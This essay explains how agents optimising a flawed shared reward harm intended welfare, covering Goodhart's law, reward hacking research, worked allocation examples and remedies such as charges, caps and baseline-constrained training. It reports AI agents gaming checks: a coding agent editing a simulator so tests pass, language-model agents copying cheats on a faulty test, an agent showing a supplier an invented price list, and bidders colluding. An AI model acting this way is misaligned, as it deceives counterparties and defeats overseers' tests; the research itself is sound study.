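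## What happens when agents optimise a flawed total too hard

A flawed total G does little damage while the agents are bad at raising it. As they improve, they find allocations where G is high but intended welfare W is not, and raising G further may start to lower W. Whether this happens depends on what G leaves out, how large its errors can be and how thoroughly the agents search.

### An example with speed and safety

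Suppose a delivery company's agents divide 10 units of computing capacity between route planning, which makes deliveries faster, and collision checks, which make them safer. The company wants both, and each extra unit helps less than the one before:

$$W = \sqrt{\text{speed}} + \sqrt{\text{safety}},$$

where speed and safety stand for the units spent on each. But the company measures only delivery times, so the agents' shared reward is G = √speed. They start with 2 units on each and 6 units unused.

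| Speed | Safety | Unused | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the agents take the unused units, so extra speed doesn't reduce safety, and G and W rise by the same amount. Once the spare units run out, the agents can raise G only by taking units from collision checks. At that point, W gains 0.18 per unit from extra speed but loses 0.35 per unit from reduced safety, so it starts to fall. The last unit lowers W the most, adding 0.16 through speed and removing 1 through safety.

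When W starts to fall depends on the agents' starting allocation. If they begin with 2 units on speed and 8 on safety, W rises from 4.24 to its maximum of 4.47 as they move to an even split, even though no units are spare, and then falls. If they begin with an even split, every shift towards speed lowers W. In both cases, W starts to fall when the next unit moved to speed adds less to W than it did in its previous use. G rises throughout, so a designer who watches only G can't tell when W starts to fall.

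### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and over-optimisation

In the example, G is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the agents optimise in place of W. The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities rely on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, cite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Her version leaves open whether optimising the measure is merely useless or harmful.

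*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several related terms that researchers use almost interchangeably. Three of them are worth distinguishing. Misspecification is a fault in G, whether or not anyone optimises it. Over-optimisation means pushing G past the point where further gains lower W, as in the move from (8, 2) to (10, 0). Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward, though formal definitions differ.

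*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if an agent can switch from one policy to another in a way that raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. The paper proves that when an agent can randomise freely over its actions, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is constant. This is because an expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs, and if two such sums have different weights, some change in the mix of actions will usually raise one and lower the other. Agents will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy, because training may never lead them to make such a switch.

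*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition assumes a reference policy, such as the system's present behaviour, and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. A strong optimiser may reach situations that the reference policy never does, where the correlation can fail.

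The delivery company's proxy is hackable under the first definition, because the move from (8, 2) to (10, 0) raises G and lowers W. Under the second, the final allocation is reward hacking if the reference is (8, 2), but not if it is the starting point, because W rose overall from 2.83 to 3.16. A company that surveyed its customers only before and after training would record that improvement and miss the 1.08 drop in W after (8, 2).

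A misspecified objective does not always lead to over-optimisation. When the two services sell in a market, profit and total surplus rise together until profit peaks, so agents that start from a low output never pass a turning point. When each unit on the cluster does harm worth 2 to outsiders, there is a turning point, but going past it only lowers welfare from 25 to 24.

### Why agents drive the unmeasured good to its minimum

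Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the speed and safety example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and W rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on an allocation, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could reduce it slightly and raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a measured attribute, so the optimisation wouldn't have settled. In the example, safety ends at its floor of 0.

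This theorem doesn't imply that people end up worse off than before, and in the example they don't. A second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. First, for every level u, the feasible allocations with W of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, complete optimisation of any proxy brings W below any level u we name.

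The square roots can't illustrate this, because safety can't fall below 0. Suppose instead that

$$W = -e^{-\text{speed}} - e^{-\text{safety}},$$

and that safety can be negative, perhaps because the company can put off maintenance and build up hazards. Speed and safety still add up to at most 10. At the starting point of 2 and 2, W is −0.27. If safety can fall to −5, the agents finish with a speed of 15 and W is about −148. If it can fall to −10, W is about −22,000. How bad the result gets depends on how far the unmeasured good can fall.

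Choosing different attributes to measure may not help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. W is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. W is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only two attributes and the others can fall to 0, the system ends with 7.07 of each measured attribute, and W is 14.1. The result is the same for any pair.

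The theorem's weakest assumption for resource allocation is that measured and unmeasured goods always compete. If crashes delay deliveries, agents that want fast deliveries have a reason to keep some collision checks. The theorem also assumes a single agent that optimises completely. Several agents with a shared total reach the same result if they find the allocation with the highest G, but they may get stuck at an equilibrium with lower G first. The coordination and credit assignment problems that hold G down can therefore protect W by accident, and solving them removes that protection.

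### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. They call for different responses, so it helps to see each in an allocation problem.

The regressional form comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a head gives spare capacity to the service with the highest forecast profit, and that true profits and forecast errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. A service whose forecast is 40 above the average then has an expected profit only 20 above it, because an unusually high forecast usually reflects both a higher true profit and an error in the service's favour. The head has still made the best available choice, but would be wrong to spend money as if the service will earn the full 40.

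The extremal form arises when a pattern that holds in familiar conditions fails in unfamiliar ones. Suppose an engineer has seen the cluster only at 2 and 4 units, where profit was 20 and 32. The engineer might fit a straight line that adds 6 per unit, which predicts a profit of 80 at 12 units. Agents that maximise this prediction will run the cluster at 12 units, and it will jam.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal move together only because something else affects both. Having many customers makes a shop use more server capacity and also earn more. An agent rewarded for the capacity in use can raise its reward by running pointless jobs, which bring in no customers.

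The adversarial form needs someone with a different goal who learns what the proxy is and exploits it. A service does this when it exaggerates its prospects to get more capacity from the head. A shared reward gives agents on the same team no reason to do this to each other, but it doesn't restrain customers, suppliers or rival firms.

### When rare errors dominate the choice

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simple model to find out when optimisation stops helping. With W for the goal and G for the proxy,

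$$G = W + \xi,$$

where ξ is the error. They model harder optimisation as more selective choice. An agent first chooses at random from the 10% of options with the highest G, then from the top 1%, and so on. They mostly assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with W.

If W and the error both follow bell curves, stronger selection keeps raising W. When the error's standard deviation is half that of W, W rises by about 80% of each further gain in G. The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

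Suppose a planner picks the allocation with the highest recorded profit from a set whose welfare differs by only a few points. Recorded profit is a good guide to welfare, except that a billing fault affects one allocation in 10,000 and adds a random amount of up to 10,000 to its profit. A planner who compares ten allocations will almost certainly meet no fault and will pick one with high welfare. Among a million allocations, about 100 have the fault, and the planner will pick the one with the largest fault. Its welfare is likely to be about average, and so lower than that of the allocation picked from ten.

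El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result a weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless and a strong one when it is harmful. Under their rule of thumb for errors with thicker tails, choosing from fewer than the top 14% of options could be counterproductive even when the correlation between G and W is 0.99. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

As long as the error is independent of W, the average welfare of the selected options can fall to that of a random choice but not below it. Independence is a reasonable assumption for billing faults, but a poor one when the total leaves people out. If G omits a harm to outsiders, the error equals that harm, which tends to be largest where W is low.

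Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that W and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed, expected W still rises with G as long as W varies more than the error. Otherwise, their formula allows expected W to fall as G rises. For example, if the variances of W and the error are 1 and 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of G lowers expected W by 0.25. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with W from the start, so a designer with some data on W could notice.

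The second case is more troubling. Welfare averages 1, errors are heavy-tailed, and the largest errors occur where welfare is close to 0. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², the options with G above 100 have an average welfare of about 1/10,000. If it falls as 1/x³, the average is about 1/1,000,000. The outcome is worse when large errors are rarer, because errors this large then occur only where welfare is even closer to 0.

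These results describe random choice among high-scoring options. A learning program moves step by step from where it started, so it may never find the rare errors. Many allocation problems also limit how large an error can be. For example, on the cluster with a harm of 2 per unit, G can overstate W by at most 24. Unlimited errors are more plausible where an allocation could cause a blackout, or where agents can interfere with the record of profit.

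In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the harmful point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a firm limit on optimisation. They are right about the first point when the designer can't measure the goal. We could find the turning point in the speed and safety example only because we had a formula for W, and a company with that formula would have used it as the reward. Maier and colleagues also treat the harmful case as the plausible default. The theory gives this less support, because it predicts harm only for certain kinds of error, and not knowing the errors is no evidence that they are of those kinds. Still, optimising too far may do more damage than stopping too early. In the example, stopping early at (5, 2) leaves W 0.59 below its value at the turning point, while going all the way to (10, 0) leaves it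 1.08 below.

### How detailed a proxy has to be

A designer could try to prevent all this by describing W in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much detail a very capable agent requires. In their model, the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the result with two baselines. One is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as random controls for a humanoid robot, which would fall over and do little harm. The other is a policy that optimises an arbitrary objective with great skill, which could leave the world worthless. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

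They prove that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a measure that grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer.

The first factor reflects the need for alternatives. Suppose the designer gives the agent a list of good allocations, but each is possible on only one day in a thousand. If the list is short, none of its allocations will be possible on many days, and the agent will then choose something the designer never considered. The list needs roughly a thousand entries, and D is roughly the amount of information needed to describe each one.

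The bound can be modest or enormous, depending on p. If the threshold is 0.5 and the value of optimising an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for its variation, is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small dataset. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are far worse, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and there might be millions or billions of outcomes to cover, but nobody has measured these quantities.

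The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another. This fits most allocation problems poorly, because giving one service slightly more capacity changes the value only slightly. In the speed and safety example, two square roots determine the value of every allocation. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the groups' values are still unrelated, so the extension doesn't cover welfare that changes gradually.

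Their result is more convincing for agents with open-ended powers. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

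A constrained agent can benefit from a much cruder proxy. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the harmless default behaviour. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy of that size gives a better result than the default at some level of optimisation pressure, provided only that some default policies turn out better than others. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a good level of pressure exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain is. In the speed and safety example, the gain is large. Agents that can use only the spare units raise W from 2.83 to 4.24, which is 95% of the maximum, even though their reward ignores safety.

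### Automated cars that stopped merging

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides some of the best-known experimental evidence on how an agent's capability affects the damage from a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, then scored them by a separate "true" reward.

In one setting, cars join a busy highway from a side road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learning program controls the acceleration of the automated ones. The true reward favours short commutes and smooth driving, but the program trained on a proxy that used average speed in place of commute time. Programs with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Those with larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the side road. Average speed rose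 because the cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute got longer because the stopped cars were held up.

Average speed and average trip time can both rise, as in this invented example. Suppose ten cars must travel 1,000 metres. If all merge and drive at 20 metres per second, their average speed is 20 metres per second and each trip takes 50 seconds. If nine drive at 25 metres per second while the tenth waits for 300 seconds, the average speed is 22.5 metres per second, but the average trip takes at least 66 seconds.

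Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents earned a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on small networks would have given little warning. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, they classified 7 of 23 trained policies as problematic, and the policy they trusted as a benchmark had a single layer of four units. In the traffic setting, letting the program choose accelerations more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

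The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the patient's cost. In a simulated epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because early restrictions are politically unpopular. Someone with different priorities could call both results improvements. The traffic result is harder to dispute, since few people would accept waiting on a side road to raise the average speed.

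The merging task has since become a standard test. Laidlaw and colleagues used it in 2025 to try out a training method that keeps the agent close to a reference policy. When they trained without any such constraint, the policy again earned a lower true reward than the reference.

One program drove all the automated cars, rather than each car learning separately, but it behaved much like a team with a shared total. Only the waiting car is delayed by its waiting, yet waiting still increases its reward because the average speed of all the cars rises. If its reward were minus its own travel time, it would have a reason to merge.

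### Failures that involve several parties

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) extends the analysis to systems that affect one another and describes five kinds of failure.

Accidental steering means that several agents together push a system into conditions that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Ten services might each learn, while total use is 2 units, that an extra unit raises profit. If all ten add a unit at once, total use reaches 12 and the cluster jams. Coordination failure means that agents with compatible goals still interfere with each other, as when both services take the 6 units that would have been ideal for one. In adversarial misalignment, one agent exploits another's known objective. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding an agent false or selected information, as Opus 5.5 did when it showed a supplier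 an invented price list. In goal co-option, one party gains control of the system that another agent relies on and changes what that agent pursues.

A shared total removes the motive for the last three kinds among members of the same team. It doesn't prevent accidental steering or coordination failure, which don't require conflicting goals. It also makes corrupting the calculation of G attractive to every agent, because an agent that does so raises its teammates' rewards along with its own. Similarly, Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that one evaluator typically scores the work of a whole team of research agents. Akhbari regards this evaluator as the part of the system most exposed to gaming, because the team optimises its score directly.

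### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other how to exploit a flawed score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

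In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table combines results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
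| A teammate's cheat, accepted but reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

The jump from 4% to 94% comes from teams in which agents had done all the cheating themselves, so other differences between the teams could have contributed. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Some agents cheated with no cheat to copy. Of 68 single agents whose instructions said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they saw an empty record and their instructions lacked that sentence.

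Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission and that the teammate's code supplies a method that works. The labels matter, since agents copied identical code less often when the record marked it as rejected. But many copied it anyway, which fits the second explanation.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. After one planted agent cheated, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a different experiment, however, where agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't.

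Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently, as Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

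The agents in these experiments had no shared reward. The system accepted or rejected each submission separately, and nobody trained the models on the results. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread through shared information alone, but they don't measure how much a shared total would add to it. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so cheating rates may be very different for agents that allocate resources.

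### Whether any agent has a reason to resist

When every agent's reward is G, that reward gives an agent no reason to correct an error that inflates G. Suppose a fault adds 100 to recorded profit and any of ten agents could repair it. Repairing it would lower every agent's reward by 100, including the repairer's. A difference reward also gives agents no reason to repair the fault, because it too is aligned with G.

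Agents with conflicting rewards can sometimes preserve something that agents sharing a total would give up. Suppose two agents each control 5 of the delivery company's units. If both are rewarded with √speed, they put all 10 units into route planning, and W is 3.16. If the second agent is rewarded with √safety instead, it puts its 5 units into collision checks, and W reaches its maximum of 4.47. Rivalry between sellers protected customers in a similar way.

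That protection covers only what some agent's reward includes. If the company also cares about noise but neither agent's reward counts it, both will ignore it. Conflict between agents also causes losses, as it did when the eleven services overused the cluster. A designer who gives up the shared total to gain a dissenting agent could easily lose more from the conflict than from the error.

A shared total also makes agreement between agents less informative. If ten agents with different rewards all favour an allocation, it is good by ten different standards. When every agent is rewarded with G, their agreement is evidence that G is high, but not that G is a good measure of W.

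Agents built on language models may resist exploiting a flawed total for reasons other than the reward. Opus 5.5 gained nothing from reporting the faulty test, so it did so because of its instructions and earlier training. Further training on a shared total could weaken this tendency. If the team's reward were the number of accepted submissions, an agent whose warning stopped its teammates from cheating would lower its own reward, and training would make such warnings rarer. Vaid's experiments involved no training, so they did not test this prediction.

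Agents may rarely resist bad behaviour even without such training. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how bad behaviour spread through a real swarm of agents that had found a message board. So far there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to object may never have seen it.

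## Ways to correct or limit a flawed total

The best remedy for a flawed total depends on how much the designer knows about the flaw. If G adds up the right benefits in the wrong way, a fairer welfare function may be enough. If G leaves out a known effect, the designer can price or cap that effect. If the designer suspects that G is wrong but doesn't know how, they have to restrain the agents or keep checking how people fare.

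### Charges and credits

The simplest correction is to add the missing effect to every agent's reward. In the market version of the two-service example, an output of X brings a total profit of X(12 − X), and customers gain X²/2. If the reward includes a fraction c of the customers' gain, the agents maximise

$$X(12 - X) + \tfrac{c}{2}X^2,$$

which is highest at X = 12/(2 − c).

| Fraction of customers' gain counted | Output | Total surplus |
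|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 | 12 | 72 |

Counting half of the customers' gain recovers 10 of the 18 units of lost surplus. On the congested cluster, counting half of the missing cost recovered a larger share of the loss, more than four-fifths.

To calculate the customers' gain, the designer has to know what they were willing to pay. A fixed credit for each unit sold requires only a count of sales. With a credit of s per unit, output is 6 + s/2, so a credit of 12 also leads to the best output. But if the designer sets the credit above 12, the agents will pay people to take units they don't want.

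Correcting one error can make things worse if another remains. Suppose each unit of output does harm worth 2 to outsiders, and the designer charges the agents 2 per unit but gives them no credit for the customers' gain. Output falls from 6 to 5, and W falls from 42 to 37.5, because the agents were already producing too little. The economist James Buchanan raised this objection in 1969 to taxing monopolists for pollution. A charge equal to the harm, without the credit, raises W only if the harm is above 8 per unit. When the harm is 2, using both the charge and the full credit brings output to 10 and W to its maximum of 50.

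The agents' incentives also depend on what the charge applies to. A charge on measured pollution would give them a reason to fit the filter from the earlier example, but a charge on output wouldn't, because they would pay the same with or without the filter.

### Charges based on the agents' own valuations

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose a scheme in which the designer doesn't have to set the price. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. A central mechanism carries out the joint action a* with the highest total value and charges agent i

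$$p_i = \max_a \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*).$$

In Groves and Loeb's scheme for a single decision, each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Ng and colleagues extend this to agents that act repeatedly, learn as they go and plan over different periods. An agent's valuation is then its expected future reward minus its expected future charges. If every agent knows how the environment works and the others report honestly, an agent does best by reporting honestly too.

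The agents must all calculate the values they report in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, two agents wait to enter a narrow tunnel with a treasure at the end, worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report those values, the first agent goes in, pays 90 and gains 10. If the first agent subtracts the expected charge and reports 10 while the second still reports 90, the second agent gets the treasure even though the first values it more.

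The scheme also needs a lot of information, because ten agents with ten options each have 10 billion joint actions to value. The agents have to learn these values from experience, and Ng and colleagues warn that it may be harder to get agents to report honestly while they are still learning.

A more basic limit is that the charges cover only harm to participants. Ng and colleagues allow a shared resource, such as a fishery, to take part as an agent that never acts and whose reward depends on how much the others consume, but someone still has to write that reward and can get it wrong. If every participant's reward is G, all the charges are zero, because the same joint action is best for all of them. The scheme therefore can't correct G unless at least one participant's reward includes what G leaves out.

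Ng and colleagues apply the scheme to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns all available resources into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them. They argue that such a market would stop the AI, because each extra paperclip would bring it less reward while the other agents would value stopping production more and more, until the mechanism halted production. But in the thought experiment, the value the AI places on extra paperclips need not decline. Ng and colleagues also accept that the argument fails if one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's, and that nobody can enforce such a mechanism on powerful agents outside platforms built for it. A company could enforce it on its own cluster.

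### Caps and other hard limits

When a harm is difficult to price, the designer can limit its quantity instead. Ng and colleagues compare the two approaches with two simulated oil refineries that can each make 100 million litres of fuel a day and earn 20 cents a litre. One emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other at the same output. With no charge, both run at full capacity and together emit about 303,000 tons a day. A charge of $190 a ton cuts this to roughly 28,000 tons. Under a cap, the regulator auctions permits for 15,000 tons a day in five lots, and the winner of each lot pays the loser's bid.

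Ng and colleagues then trained learning programs to bid for the permits. The price depended heavily on how they rewarded the programs.

| Bidding method | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: bid the full value of each lot | about $750 |
| Learning, rewarded with own profit | $100 |
| Learning, rewarded with the shared total | $0 |
| Learning, rewarded for own profit and the rival's loss | about $550 |

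When rewarded with the shared total, the programs learned to let the winner have each lot for free. The loser's bid sets the winner's price, so any losing bid above zero only takes money from the team. The programs communicated only through the auction.

This collusion didn't weaken the cap, because there were still permits for only 15,000 tons. But it eliminated the revenue, which was $11.2 million a day under the simple rule and could have compensated people harmed by the pollution. The regulator also can't tell from a price of zero how much it would cost to tighten the cap.

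Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows when a charge is better than a cap. Suppose the agents' reward includes the customers' gain, and the most that anyone would pay for a unit is 10 on quiet days and 14 on busy days. If each unit does harm worth 2, a charge of 2 leads to an output of 8 on quiet days and 12 on busy days, which maximizes W on both. A cap of 10 leads to an output of 10 every day, and W is 2 lower than under the charge. If output instead does no harm up to 10 units but causes a blackout beyond that, the cap prevents the blackout, while the charge allows one every busy day.

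A limit can work well even if the designer chooses it roughly. In the delivery company example, W was √speed + √safety, and agents rewarded only for speed ended with no safety and a W of 3.16. If the company requires them to spend a minimum amount of capacity on collision checks, any minimum from 2 to 8 units gives a W of at least 4.24, or 95% of the maximum. The company can therefore choose a good minimum without knowing what safety is worth, as long as it knows that both extremes are bad.

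The agents will go right up to the limit, so the limit has to apply to what matters. A minimum amount of computing capacity for checks doesn't ensure that the checks are good, and a cap on a city's total pollution allows all of it to fall on one neighbourhood.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Charges and caps help only with effects the designer has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) addresses rewards that worked in the conditions the designer had in mind but may fail in new ones. The paper's agent treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal.

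The agent starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It then estimates how likely a designer with each goal would have been to write this reward. The method assumes that designers usually, but not always, choose rewards that work well in the original conditions:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is by the standard of that goal, and β is how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability for each goal. In new conditions, the agent picks the action whose worst outcome across the likely goals is best.

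Suppose a designer writes "total profit" as the reward for a cluster that runs only by day, and the company later starts running it at night. The agent considers three equally likely goals. The designer may want only profit, profit minus 10 for each unit used at night because the fans keep neighbours awake, or profit minus 5 for each unit used by day. The only other reward the designer might have written is profit minus 5 per unit.

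Rewarding total profit leads to 6 units by day, and the alternative leads to 3.5. A designer with the day-time cost in mind would score these results at 6 and 12.25, so "total profit" would have been a poor choice of reward. With β = 0.5, such a designer would write "total profit" with a probability of only 4%, compared with 96% under each of the other two goals. The probability that the designer had the day-time cost in mind therefore drops to about 2%. The other two goals remain equally likely, at about 49% each, because they give the same score to everything that happens by day.

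| Units used at night | Value if only profit matters | Value if night use costs 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | −24 |

An agent that takes the written reward literally uses 6 units. A cautious agent uses 1, because that gives the best worst-case result. If the neighbours don't mind the noise, the cautious agent gives up 25 of a possible 36, so asking them would be worthwhile.

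The paper's main test used a simulated robot whose designer had written a reward for maps with grass and dirt but no lava. On new maps with lava, the robot usually avoided it, while a robot that took the reward literally often drove through it. The method fails if none of the candidate goals includes the missing effect. For example, if they all leave out the effect on neighbours, the agent will run the cluster at night with no uncertainty about whether it should.

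### Staying near a trusted baseline

Sometimes the designer can't list the possible goals but has reason to trust the system's present behaviour. The training method that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025 uses that behaviour as a baseline. It rewards the agent for raising the proxy and penalises it for changing how often each situation and action occurs.

Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on correlated proxies, train the agent against the worst true reward that is still consistent with the proxy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the baseline. If we rescale both so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, we can write

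$$\text{true reward} = r \times \text{proxy} + \sqrt{1 - r^2} \times U,$$

where U is an unknown quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the baseline. Let P be the average proxy reward after training, and measure how far behaviour has moved by

$$D^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{new frequency} - \text{old frequency})^2}{\text{old frequency}},$$

where the sum covers every combination of situation and action. The true reward then improves on the baseline by at least

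$$rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2 - P^2}.$$

The first term is the gain that the correlation supports, and the second is the largest loss that U could cause. D² is the whole change in behaviour and P² is the part that the proxy accounts for, so U could cause a loss only through the remainder. Training maximises this lower bound. In the same units, Laidlaw and colleagues' method maximises P minus √(1 − r²) times D, so it also penalises the part of the change that raises the proxy.

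Suppose a baseline divides its time equally between four allocations with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and that r is 0.8.

| Behaviour after training | P | D² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time on each high-scoring allocation | 1 | 1 | +0.80 |
| All the time on one high-scoring allocation | 1 | 3 | −0.05 |

An agent that uses the two high-scoring allocations equally gets the same proxy reward as one that settles on a single allocation, but only the equal mix is sure to be an improvement. The correlation shows that the two allocations are good on average, so one of them could still be bad.

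Liu and colleagues tested their method on the highway merging, epidemic and diabetes treatment tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a tomato-watering game and a language model trained on human preferences. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. Better worst-case results are expected, since the method trains for the worst case. Both methods estimate D with a neural network, and part of the gap arose because the earlier method had trained its network too little, so its agents still reached situations the baseline never visited. Training that network more also improved the earlier method.

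These methods depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline never visits a situation, the correlation there is unknown and the worst case has no limit, so an agent that follows the theory avoids it. For example, if the two services have only ever used 2 or 4 units of capacity in total, an agent restricted to those levels will never jam the cluster, but it will also never discover that using 6 units raises G from 32 to 36. If the baseline already treats some people badly, a guarantee of doing no worse is of little use to them.

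The designer also has to choose r. If r is too high, the agent relies too much on the proxy, and if it is too low, the agent stays close to the baseline. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.3 for merging and 0.9 for diabetes. A designer who can measure W in a sample of ordinary cases could estimate r directly.

### Agents that keep their own objectives

When agents belong to different owners, the designer may not be able to assign their rewards. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), the agents learn how much of their rewards to share. Each agent starts with a reward that is 99% its own result, and divides its result among itself and the others in shares that add up to 1. It tries a small random change in these shares for a while. If its reward falls during the trial, it adjusts the shares in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues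 derive this rule from an estimate of the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour.

In a four-driver road network with a harmful shortcut, like the one Wolpert and Tumer describe, commutes averaged close to 65 minutes with reward sharing, compared with 80 when each driver minimises their own time. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, five agents with reward sharing collected more in total than agents that learned separately. They also took turns cleaning, whereas agents trained directly on the total always split into three that ate apples and two that only cleaned. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that sharing doesn't create or destroy reward, so these gains are experimental results.

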